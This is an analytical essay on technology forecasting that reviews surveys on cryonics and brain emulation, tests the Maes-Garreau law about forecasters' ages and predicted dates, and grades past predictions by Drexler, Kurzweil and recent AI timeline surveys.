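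The respondents also estimated the chance that each proposed method would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. The average was 62% for whole brain emulation, 53% for molecular nanotechnology and 23% for conventional cell repair, which is the survey's name for Freitas's plan. These estimates have no deadline and are conditional on the organisations surviving and keeping their patients preserved. With a 1% yearly risk of failure until 2125, the 62% for emulation falls to about 23%. Five of the 22 respondents leaned towards thinking that an emulation would not really be the person revived.

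McKenzie and colleagues admit that their sample is biased. They recruited speakers at a biostasis conference and people in their own professional networks. Practitioners chose the field, and some depend on it for income. Several of the paper's authors run or work for organisations that preserve people or plan to. These biases probably make the dates too early and the odds too high.

McKenzie thinks the dates for reversible freezing are too early. A single mixture of protective chemicals would have to work for every organ at once, and researchers can't yet reliably freeze and rewarm many organs even one at a time. He also notes that some respondents seem to expect a technological singularity soon, so their early dates for cryonics are largely AI forecasts. McKenzie leaves transformative AI out of his own estimate, and concedes that this may be like estimating the temperature on Everest without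 considering its height.

### Neuroscientists and physicians

Two larger surveys polled people outside the field, though cryonics researchers ran both. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. The median respondent saw a 40% chance that a perfectly preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the brain's activity in life. Respondents disagreed considerably. On the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from such a brain, their answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

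The neuroscientists also gave dates, which makes this survey more useful for judging timelines. These are the median years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species:

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worm *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents had to choose from a list that jumps from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so "2125" covers anything from about 2110 to 2137. Only 7% of the general neuroscientists and 12% of the memory specialists replied. However, the invitation described the survey only as about memory, so it probably did not attract people with a special interest in uploading. The worm forecast is valuable because it can be checked 80 years before the human one. If nobody has emulated a worm by 2055, the neuroscientists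 will have been overconfident about the easiest case, and their dates for humans will deserve less trust.

In October 2025 the same three researchers surveyed 334 American doctors through Sermo, an online platform for health workers (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, 2026). The doctors considered an elderly patient whom a team had preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies showing intact synapses. Their median estimate of the chance of eventual revival was 25%, although 47% of them called the idea somewhat or very implausible. They gave no dates, so their estimate is compatible with revival in 2060 or in 2600. In *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston says openly that he wants preservation to work and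 asks sceptics to repeat the survey.

The three groups answered different questions, so the drop from 62% among practitioners to 40% among neuroscientists and 25% among doctors may not mean that optimism falls with distance from the field. The practitioners judged whether a method could revive *any* of the people preserved so far, which is easier than reviving one particular patient. The neuroscientists judged whether an emulation would behave like the original, and the doctors judged revival itself.

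The practitioners and neuroscientists answered one identically worded question, on whether long-term memories are stored mainly in the connections between neurons. About 81% of the practitioners agreed, compared with 70.5% of the neuroscientists. That gap amounts to about two people in a group of 21 practitioners, so at least on the basic science, the practitioners are not far from the mainstream.

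### Dates for uploading

Pattie Maes's collection of uploading predictions from the early 1990s is interesting mainly for the forecasters' ages. The best-known of the other forecasts come from people who had very different events in mind.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist often listed among the prophets of uploading, gave his firmest dates for robots. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade, with the last reaching general human competence between 2030 and 2040. He thought copying nervous systems directly was a very slow way to get there. He gave the last generation a processing power of 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). A year later, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) raised this to 30 million but kept the same decade. He believed computing improved a thousandfold every twenty years,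 so the tenfold increase should have delayed his forecast by almost seven years.

Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for uploading a human brain. The neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The 2045 Initiative, which the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in 2011, planned to move a living brain into an artificial body by 2025 and a personality into an artificial brain by 2035. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation that estimated when the necessary computers would be available.

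| Forecaster and year | Event | Date | Horizon (years) | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1993 | Robots with general human competence | 2040 | 47 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Uploading a human mind | 2039 | 34 | Not yet due |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | $1 million computer for a simple model of a human brain | 2019 | 11 | Missed by at least 7 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | $1 million computer for a detailed electrical model | 2033 | 25 | Not yet due |
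| Markram, 2009 | Working model of a human brain | 2019 | 10 | Missed by at least 7 years |
| 2045 Initiative, 2011 | Living brain in an artificial body | 2025 | 14 | Missed by at least 1 year |
| 2045 Initiative, 2011 | Personality in an artificial brain | 2035 | 24 | Not yet due |

Three of the seven forecasts have failed, but none of those three was about uploading. The two uploading forecasts, from Kurzweil and the 2045 Initiative, are still open, so these seven forecasts don't support the claim that uploading predictions have already failed.

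Markram's failed prediction was the worst, because he was running a large simulation project and should have known how hard the work was. In 2015 his team published a model of a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. The European programme that grew out of his plans ended in 2023 without a working model of a whole human brain. The 2045 Initiative missed a step scheduled for ten years before the upload, which makes its upload date of 2035 very hard to believe.

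### A roadmap that people can check

If a prediction gives only a date, such as 2039, readers cannot use it to judge progress before then. Sandberg and Bostrom treated scanning, modelling and computing as separate problems, and estimated how much computing power each level of detail would require. A model that treats every neuron as a simple unit that fires when its input is high enough would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second. A model of each neuron's detailed electrical behaviour would need 10²² operations per second, and one that tracks the states of protein complexes would need 10²⁷. They estimated that a $1 million computer would reach these speeds in 2019, 2033 and 2052.

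The date of 2019 was too early. Frontier became the first supercomputer to officially reach 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, and it cost about $600 million. Chips designed for AI have since come much closer to the target price, although they use much less precise arithmetic. But *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that large simulations run short of memory, and of fast links between processors, before they run short of computing speed. The most serious shortage is of data about real brains.

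Their review covers progress on each part of the problem since 2008. Electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and can now record several thousand. Microscopes can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but too slowly to catch every signal. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a zebrafish's.

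Progress in brain mapping suggests a rough date for emulation. Researchers published a wiring diagram of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and of all 139,255 neurons in a fly's brain in 2024, so the number mapped doubled about every 4.3 years. At that pace, a complete mouse map would arrive around 2063 and a human one around 2107. These dates are close to the neuroscientists' medians for emulation, but extrapolating from two points gives weak evidence, and AI is making the tracing much cheaper.

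Emulating a brain also takes more than a map of its wiring. Forty years after the worm's wiring diagram, nobody has faithfully emulated the worm, and the median neuroscientist doesn't expect anyone to until 2045.

### Brain emulation in 2026

Most of the recent excitement has been about flies. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly walking and grooming under the control of a model of a real fly's brain. The model can't form memories, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains. In September, programmers connected a newly released map of a male fly's nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons, to the video game Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how such demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded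 flies". In many of them, the behaviour came mainly from software trained on top of the fly's wiring. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on one track of the rhythm game, made little use of visual input and couldn't play any other track.

In October, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) reported a more careful experiment in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They built a network of 172,433 simple neurons from the map of a female fly and put it in a simulated body without training it. Two fixed rules connected the network to the body, one for the senses and one for the legs. The simulated fly found its way around obstacles to 95% of the odour sources. It reached only 18% when the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number each neuron had, and 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off. This is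 good evidence that the wiring alone accounts for a lot of behaviour.

Minnick and colleagues tested 15 simulated pathways whose roles in real flies are known, using criteria they had written in advance, and seven passed. The failures show what a wiring map leaves out. The signal for an escape jump stopped before it reached the motor neuron, until the researchers added an electrical connection that the map doesn't record. A smell activated 68% of the neurons in the simulated fly's memory centre, compared with 5–10% in a living fly, until they reduced one class of connections to 15% of their original strength. They also added a simple form of learning, which made the simulated fly avoid a smell it had previously approached.

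Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. A model whose connections need correcting by hand is still some way from that. In November 2026, Stanford researchers announced a plan for a "digital twin" of the human brain. This may be further away, since it depends on training a model on five years of new data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful.

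Researchers lack a way to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes using machine learning to do this. Researchers would stimulate a piece of living tissue, record how its cells respond, and then image the same tissue in molecular detail. With enough pairs of recordings and images, a model could predict how a cell behaves from its image alone. Nobody has collected nearly enough pairs, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

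Kording and colleagues give no date for success, but they name a test that could prove them wrong. They suggest starting with the retina, where researchers can control the incoming light and record the outgoing signals, and they accept that the programme has failed if the method doesn't work there.

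## Testing whether predicted dates follow the predictor's age

In 1993, Pattie Maes made the first known attempt to check whether people predict that the technologies they hope for will arrive within their own lifetimes. She presented it in a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a technology and art conference in Linz, Austria. Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and plotted the dates they gave alongside the years they would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, her former postdoctoral supervisor, attended the conference and wrote in his book *Flesh and Machines* that the years "matched up for each of them" (the passage is reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All*).

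Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she included, how old they were or how closely the years matched. The ages matter because ten forty-year-olds who all said "thirty years from now" would each have named the year they turned seventy, even if none of them had thought about death. Hans Moravec, one of the best-known forecasters of the time, doesn't fit the pattern. He predicted robots that match people for 2040, when he would be about 91, and he thought uploading was a slower route.

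The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope while reporting for his book *Radical Evolution*. He suggested that people also tend to expect other technologies within their own lifetimes once those technologies start to look achievable. In 2007 Kevin Kelly and a researcher collected all the singularity predictions they could find and charted them against the forecasters' dates of birth. Kelly reports on The Technium that half of the forecasters expected the singularity within their lifetimes, assuming they lived to 100.

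Kelly then named the Maes-Garreau point, the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. His law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point. This is much weaker than the pattern Brooks described. The strict form of the law puts the predicted date just before the forecaster's expected death, while Kelly's loose form allows any date before that death.

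Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they picture a future they might live to see. If that is right, forecasters would name dates within their lifetimes even for technologies that offered them no hope of avoiding death. Confirming the law would therefore not by itself show that the fear of death produced the dates.

### What was wrong with Kelly's list

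A LessWrong commenter found that Kelly's list misrepresented every forecaster the commenter knew. The list gave 2004 for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spread his probability over the whole twenty-first century and beyond. It put Yudkowsky under 2005, the earliest year in his range of 2005 to 2020, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky under 2070, although Minsky had also given a range of 5 to 500 years.

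Kurzweil's entry was 2045, his date for the singularity, but he expected uploading and life extension about a decade earlier. He was born in 1948, so he would be 97 in 2045 and in his eighties for most of the 2030s. The choice of date therefore affects the result, and a test of whether he expects these technologies to arrive in time to save him should use the earlier one.

The list also left out people who thought superintelligent machines were possible but a long way off. The commenter named Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good, Stephen Hawking and several others, and suspected that Kelly's search had missed anyone who didn't use the word "singularity".

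The commenter proposed a survey that would avoid these problems. Researchers would e-mail living people, so that nobody had to interpret old writings, and ask for a range or a probability distribution instead of a single year. They would select people by something other than their predictions, such as attendance at an AI conference.

### The test

Suppose we have a list of forecasters with their ages and their horizons. We can fit a line:

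horizon = c + b × age

Under the strict law, each horizon equals the years the forecaster has left:

horizon = expected age at death − age

The slope b is therefore −1. If everyone expects to die at 80, a 30-year-old forecaster says "fifty years" and a 70-year-old says "ten years". Under a constant horizon, both give the same number, such as twenty, and the slope is 0.

The list needs predictions that different people made at about the same time. A single forecaster who repeats one date for decades will also produce a slope of −1, because the horizon shrinks by a year for each year the forecaster ages. Aubrey de Grey's horizon for longevity escape velocity shrank because his predicted date moved so little, which isn't evidence that his age influenced the date he first chose.

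Selection can also hide a real effect. Young people who join a company to build AGI often do so because they think it is close, so they will have short horizons whatever they feel about death. That raises the slope to near zero or above.

The loose law doesn't predict a slope, so the usual test is to count how many predicted dates fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. The count is hard to interpret because young forecasters satisfy the law almost automatically. Someone aged 25 who expects to live to 80 satisfies it by naming any date in the next 55 years.

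### What to expect if nobody thinks about death

A count of dates near death, or before it, needs a baseline for comparison. Suppose forecasters' ages are spread evenly from 30 to 70, all of them will die at 80, and every one of them says "twenty years". The predicted dates then arrive when they are between 50 and 90. A date falls within five years of death if the forecaster will be between 75 and 85 when it comes, which means that they are between 55 and 65 now. That is ten years out of a forty-year spread:

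10 ÷ 40 = 25%

So a quarter of the dates would land close to the forecaster's death by accident. The same calculation for other horizons gives:

| Everyone says | Dates before the forecaster's death | Dates within five years of death |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 100% | 0% |
| 10 years | 100% | 12.5% |
| 20 years | 75% | 25% |
| 30 years | 50% | 25% |
| 40 years | 25% | 25% |
| 60 years | 0% | 0% |

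These imaginary forecasters all ignore their age when making predictions, yet three quarters of those who say "twenty years" satisfy the loose law. Kelly's assumption of a 100-year life makes the law even easier to satisfy. With the same spread of ages and death at 100, everyone who says "thirty years" would live to the predicted date, and so would half of the forecasters if they all said "fifty years". Kelly's finding that half of the dates fell within the forecasters' lives is therefore no evidence that they chose earlier dates so that they would live to see the technology.

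### The database of AI predictions

The largest test so far is in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Wang and Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI. Many gave no date, and some were arguments that AI is impossible. The other 95 could be read as dates for human-level AI.

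Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year. He used these rules:

- For a range, take the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% probability, take that year.
- For a survey of experts, take the answer of the median expert.
- For a date for something slightly below or above human level, take the date unchanged, since the list had few of either and about as many of one as of the other.

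Phrases like "within thirty years" and "during this century" were harder to convert to a single date, because they could describe a range or a deadline. Armstrong judged which was meant from the surrounding passage. Reading "within thirty years" as a range puts the date at the midpoint, 15 years away, while reading it as a deadline puts it 30 years away.

For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster would die. They subtracted the year of expected death from the predicted year, so a prediction that fit the strict law exactly would score zero. For example, in 1950, at about 38, Turing predicted that machines would do fairly well at his imitation game by 2000. If he could expect to live to 80, he would die in 1992, so his score is +8.

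Twelve of the 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the data did not support the Maes-Garreau law. They didn't calculate what share to expect by chance, but doing so strengthens their conclusion. If all of the forecasters had followed the strict law, nearly 100% of the dates would have been close to their expected deaths. If none of them had thought about death and all had said "twenty years", the figure would have been about 25%. The actual figure is slightly lower, so fear of death isn't needed to explain it.

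With a sample of 55, the usual 95% interval around 22% runs from 13% to 34%. Suppose some forecasters chose dates near their own expected deaths, and the other forecasters' dates fell near theirs 25% of the time by chance. For the total to reach 34%, about one forecaster in eight would have to be choosing dates this way. The list includes some very distant dates, which can't fall near anyone's death. If a quarter of forecasters said "sixty years" or more and the rest said twenty or thirty, the baseline would fall to about 19%, and up to one in five could be doing so. A few forecasters may well base their AI dates on their own life expectancy, but most don't.

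In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong reported a lower figure from an earlier count, in which only 6 of 37 predictions (16%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. For that count, Kaj Sotala assumed a lifespan of 80 years and kept only one prediction per person, so that people who made many predictions wouldn't dominate. He posted all 37 differences between predicted date and expected death in the comments. Their wide spread counts against the strict law, although the median is close to it, at 2 years after expected death. The differences range from 41 years before expected death to 184 years after it, with eleven predictions at least ten years before and ten at least thirty years after.

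A group's typical predicted date can happen to fall near the end of its typical member's life. If forecasters are about 50 on average and usually name a date about 30 years away, the typical date will fall around the time they turn 80. Only the variation among forecasters can show whether they adjust their dates to their own ages. According to Brooks's summary of Maes's talk, each person's date matched their own expected lifespan, which would be strong evidence of adjustment if her forecasters differed much in age.

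Sotala's figures also count against the loose law. Of the 65 predictions he could classify, 31 put AI's arrival within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 did not. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 (41%) fell within the forecaster's lifetime. Kelly's law requires a majority, but it covers only "favorable" predictions. Sotala's count includes people who were neutral or afraid, so a defender could reasonably ask to count the hopeful forecasters separately.

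One reader suggested pairing the real ages with the real predictions at random and counting how many dates fall within the forecaster's lifetime, which would be a better baseline than an invented spread of ages. If the shuffled list looks like the true one, the forecasters' ages didn't affect their dates. Another commenter replied that the two lists looked roughly alike. This method needs no assumption about ages or horizons, and anyone with the spreadsheet can repeat it thousands of times.

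### Age and horizon in the edited database

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, cleaned up the same data, as described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The group removed summaries of large surveys, duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI, and predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart. It also removed some entries that appeared to come from a biased search, and added predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. These changes reduced the number of dated predictions from 95 to 65.

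In this version, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the horizon is −0.017. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and this one would be −1 if everyone followed the strict law exactly. Older people expected AI sooner than younger people, but by too little to matter.

The correlation of −0.017 rules out a tight connection between age and date, but not a loose one. With 65 predictions, its 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.23. Suppose each forecaster started from the years they had left and added a random error, typically 50 years in either direction. With ages spread evenly from 30 to 70, the correlation would be only about −0.22, which is inside the interval. If the typical error were 10 years, the correlation would be about −0.76, which is well outside it. A few extremely distant dates in the list add this kind of noise, so it would also help to compare the ranks of the ages and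 horizons, which extreme values distort less.

### Experts who were not experts

Armstrong and Sotala also compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts". AI was expected in 16 to 25 years in 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%), and the two groups' charts looked almost identical. Experts also disagreed with each other, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that expertise added nothing to these forecasts. This didn't surprise them, because AI forecasters almost never find out whether they were right.

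This comparison rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the public spreadsheet has no column for experts. It has a column for how each forecaster arrived at the date, where the entry "expert authority" means that the forecast relied on an expert's intuition. Exactly 62 predictions have that label, the same as the supposed number of experts. Sotala agreed that this was probably what had gone wrong.

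As a result, an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted a researcher could count as an expert. Brooks, Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber appeared in both groups. Grace thinks the label matches real expertise fairly often, but not well enough for the finding to mean much.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields:

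| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are very small. With only 13 AGI researchers, 54% means seven people. Even so, those who were trying to build AGI seem to have been much more optimistic than other AI researchers. In AI Impacts' edited version of the data, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers writing since 2000 and 2051 for other AI researchers.

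This 18-year gap could come from wishful thinking, from AGI researchers' better information about their own projects, or from people who think AGI is far away working on something else. The predictors' ages don't help to choose between these explanations. They only show that if AGI researchers were engaging in wishful thinking, it didn't lead them to predict AGI just before their own deaths.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

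Over a third of the 95 predictions put AI between about 15 and 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala thought this fitted the other common explanation for AI dates, the constant-horizon pattern. A date about twenty years away is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong during their career. They called the clustering of dates in this range weak evidence that experts prefer them.

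The pattern requires the horizon to stay the same as the years go by. A cluster at twenty years isn't enough to show this, because many people writing in the same decade could all have expected AI around 2030. Armstrong and Sotala looked for the pattern in the 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the AI slump of the 1980s and 1990s. The horizons in these failed predictions had much the same spread as those in the whole list, so Armstrong and Sotala warned that newer forecasters were probably making the same mistakes.

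AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows that this inference fails. Short predictions come due first, so a list of failures should contain more short predictions than the full list even if forecasters never change. Say that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed:

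| Horizon | All predictions | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 | 3 |
| 20 years | 3 | 2 |
| 30 years | 3 | 1 |

Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed predictions resembled the full list, which suggests that later forecasters named shorter horizons than earlier ones did.

The better method is to compare old predictions with new ones directly. AI Impacts split the edited list at the year 2000 and found very similar horizons on both sides. The share of forecasters expecting AI within a given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two groups, which could easily happen by chance. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon was 0.13, so later forecasters put AI slightly further away. This supports a constant horizon, but most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another, which is too short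 a period to reveal much of a trend.

All six predictions from before 1980 had horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be about 1.6%. An early survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie suggests that AI researchers of the time were not generally reckless. His 63 respondents gave a median of fifty years, longer than in most modern surveys. The survey seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so the true median could have been lower. The six public forecasters were still more optimistic than Michie's respondents, probably because it was optimists who volunteered dates.

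AI Impacts found the same difference between statements and surveys in later data. Surveys gave median dates roughly a decade later than public statements from similar groups, although about half of the comparisons showed no clear gap.

Even a truly constant horizon, where the technology is always predicted to be the same number of years away, would be only modest evidence of bias, because an honest forecaster can produce one when nothing happens in the field. It becomes suspicious when a lot has happened and the horizon still hasn't changed.

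### Technologies that would save the forecaster

Predictions about AI may not be the fairest test of the motive argument. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that human-level AI wouldn't directly save anyone from dying, whereas uploading would. If people choose dates because they want to live, the effect should be strongest for technologies that would keep them alive. So the law may hold for uploading or the singularity, as Maes and Kelly thought, even if it fails for AI.

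The 1995 *Wired* panel provides a small test, because the magazine also asked the five researchers when nanotechnology would repair human cells, which is about as close to a cure for death as any item on the list. The ages below are approximate, and Brenner's is based on the assumption that he was 22 when he received his first degree in 1982.

| Panellist | Age in 1995 | Date for cell repair | Horizon (years) | Age at that date |
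|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smalley | 52 | 2010 | 15 | 67 |
| Birge | 49 | 2030 | 35 | 84 |
| Hall | 41 | 2050 | 55 | 96 |
| Drexler | 40 | 2018 | 23 | 63 |
| Brenner | 35 | 2035 | 40 | 75 |

The least-squares slope of horizon on age is −1.1, close to the strict law's −1, but with only five people the 95% interval runs from about −4.7 to 2.4. That interval includes the strict law (−1), a constant horizon (0) and the opposite of the strict law (1), so the slope can't distinguish between them.

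The last column is more useful. If the panellists expected to die at 80, two of the five dates (Birge's and Brenner's) fall within five years of death. If each date had a 25% chance of falling in that window, at least two of the five would do so by chance 37% of the time. Drexler and Smalley expected cell repair well before they reached old age, and Hall expected it when he would be 96. Drexler had thought more than anyone else on the panel about using nanotechnology to defeat death, and his date fell about 17 years before he would turn 80.

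The same people's dates for the first assembler follow age much more clearly. The dates get later in exact order from the oldest panellist (Smalley, 2000) to the youngest (Brenner, 2025), and each panellist would be between 56 and 65 in the year they predicted. The slope is −1.3, with an interval from about −2.0 to −0.6, which excludes a constant horizon. If age had no effect, there would be a 1 in 120 chance of the dates falling in that exact order.

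That looks like a version of the strict law with retirement in place of death. A researcher might hope to see the machine while still young enough to work on it. Fear of death is a poor explanation, since Hall expected the assembler to arrive when he was 56 and the treatment that might save him to arrive forty years later.

The result may also be a fluke. *Wired* asked about five milestones, and anyone who tests several of them is likely to find a pattern in one by chance. Hall and Drexler are only about a year apart in age, so a small error could break the perfect order. The pattern is worth testing on a larger group of engineers who predicted when a machine they were working on would arrive.

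Four well-known forecasts of life-saving technology don't cluster near the forecaster's expected death either. De Grey's first recorded date for escape velocity was about 2033, when he will be 70. Kurzweil's date from 2018 was about 2029, when he will be 81, which fits the strict law. But Mike Darwin would have been only about 50 when he expected brain-rejuvenating drugs, and Dmitry Itskov will be about 55 in 2035, the 2045 Initiative's date for uploading. All four dates fall within a normal lifespan or close to it, so they satisfy the loose law.

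Four famous men are a badly chosen sample, and the younger ones were almost certain to pass the loose test. Their predictions still count against a careless version of the motive argument, in which every hopeful date falls near the end of the forecaster's expected lifetime. To settle the question for life extension and uploading, we would need predictions made at about the same time by many forecasters of different ages, and nobody has yet compiled them.

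### Age in recent AI surveys

Modern surveys of AI researchers meet the three conditions that Kelly's critic proposed. Survey teams contact living people, ask for probabilities, and choose respondents by their publications or positions, but they rarely publish results by age.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in full by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of it by 2047. In similar surveys, the 50% date was 2060 in 2022 and 2061 in 2016.

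These dates don't fit a constant horizon. The researchers put the technology 45 years ahead in 2016, 38 years ahead in 2022, and 24 years ahead in 2023. If the horizon had stayed at 45 years, the predicted date would have moved to 2067 in 2022 and 2068 in 2023.

The 2022 survey asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, which is a rough substitute for age. One reader plotted those answers against the predicted dates and found almost no relationship. The more experienced researchers had a slight tendency to expect the technology later, although under the strict law they should have expected it much sooner.

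An effect of age would also be hard to detect because the wording of the question has much larger effects. In 2023, respondents who gave a year for each probability reached 50% in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for each year reached it in 34. Grace and colleagues also asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every human job, which seems to be nearly the same event, and got 2116, when hardly any of those respondents will be alive. An analyst could therefore make the loose law appear to hold by choosing the question about tasks, or to fail by choosing the one about jobs.

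Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has newer forecasts from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100, and expected it in 2050 if so. The superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave 2047. An expert who was 55 when surveyed would be 79 in 2050, and one who was 35 would be 59. Without a breakdown by age, the median doesn't show whether older experts gave earlier dates.

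Adding a question about year of birth would take little effort. Suppose 300 people answered, with ages spread evenly from 30 to 70 and horizons that typically varied by 30 years around the trend. The 95% margin on the slope would be about 0.3 in either direction, easily small enough to distinguish a slope of −1 from 0. Asking whether each person expects to benefit from AGI would also help, since Kelly's law is about favourable predictions.

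Testing the strict law against the shortest current forecasts doesn't require a survey. A 45-year-old who expects to die at 80 and follows the strict law should predict AGI in about 2061. If that person predicts 2028 instead, the fear of dying just before AGI arrives can't explain the date. The loose law allows 2028, but it also allows every other date up to 2061.

Hope could make forecasts too early even if predicted dates don't follow the predictor's age. AI Impacts suggested testing this by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Grace and colleagues asked about both in a 2023 survey, in which 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. A researcher with access to the individual answers could make the comparison without running another survey.

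## Comparing the record with forecasts of computing and AI

Forecasters' ages explain very little about the dates they predict, so the misses need another explanation. Transhumanists may be bad at predicting when technologies will arrive, in which case their AGI dates will probably be bad too. Or assemblers and cures for ageing may be unusually hard to make, in which case the misses are weak evidence about software forecasts. Comparing the same person's forecasts for software and for these other technologies can help separate the two explanations.

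### Drexler and the *Extropy* panel

Drexler made one of the better computing predictions of the 1980s. In *Engines of Creation*, he predicted a worldwide hypertext system of linked documents within about ten years. The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, and tens of millions of people were using it by 1996. Few people expected this. When enthusiasts travelled to explain hypertext, audiences asked who would pay to make all the links and why anyone would want to put documents online.

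Drexler's forecasts about matter went much worse. In 1995 *Extropy* magazine asked him, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other people to predict when a range of events would happen, from indefinite human lifespans to self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok graded the answers in 2023, and Drexler came last of the seven. He had expected that by 2026 people would have assemblers, revive cryonics patients, upload minds and run much of the economy far from Earth.

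One of Drexler's defenders argued that if everything on the list arrived in the next thirty years, Drexler would have been wrong by a factor of two, and that this would be mostly a success. A critic was very confident that no more than one of the events would happen in that time. Either way, Drexler expected the assembler to make the other three possible, so the four forecasts should not be counted as separate mistakes.

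Drexler also got computing wrong when his forecast depended on the assembler. In 1993 he predicted a million supercomputers in a pocket by about 2015, assuming that manufacturers would build chips out of individual molecules. The Web, by contrast, ran on computers and telephone lines that already existed. His record therefore suggests that new software for existing machines is easier to forecast than a new kind of object that people must first learn to make. AGI could belong to either group, depending on whether it needs much better hardware.

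Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and superhuman AI at about the same time. Both dates were too early, so his early record doesn't show even that division.

### Four grades for Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil made far more predictions than either of them. His *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes computers, medicine, roads and warfare in 2009 and 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false.

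Nine volunteers whom Armstrong recruited judged 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, from a website where volunteers earn points for good works, judged 30% true and 57% false. Kurzweil had marked himself right on 102 of 108 predictions by one count and 127 of 147 by another. In 2020 Armstrong repeated this with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them strongly wrong.

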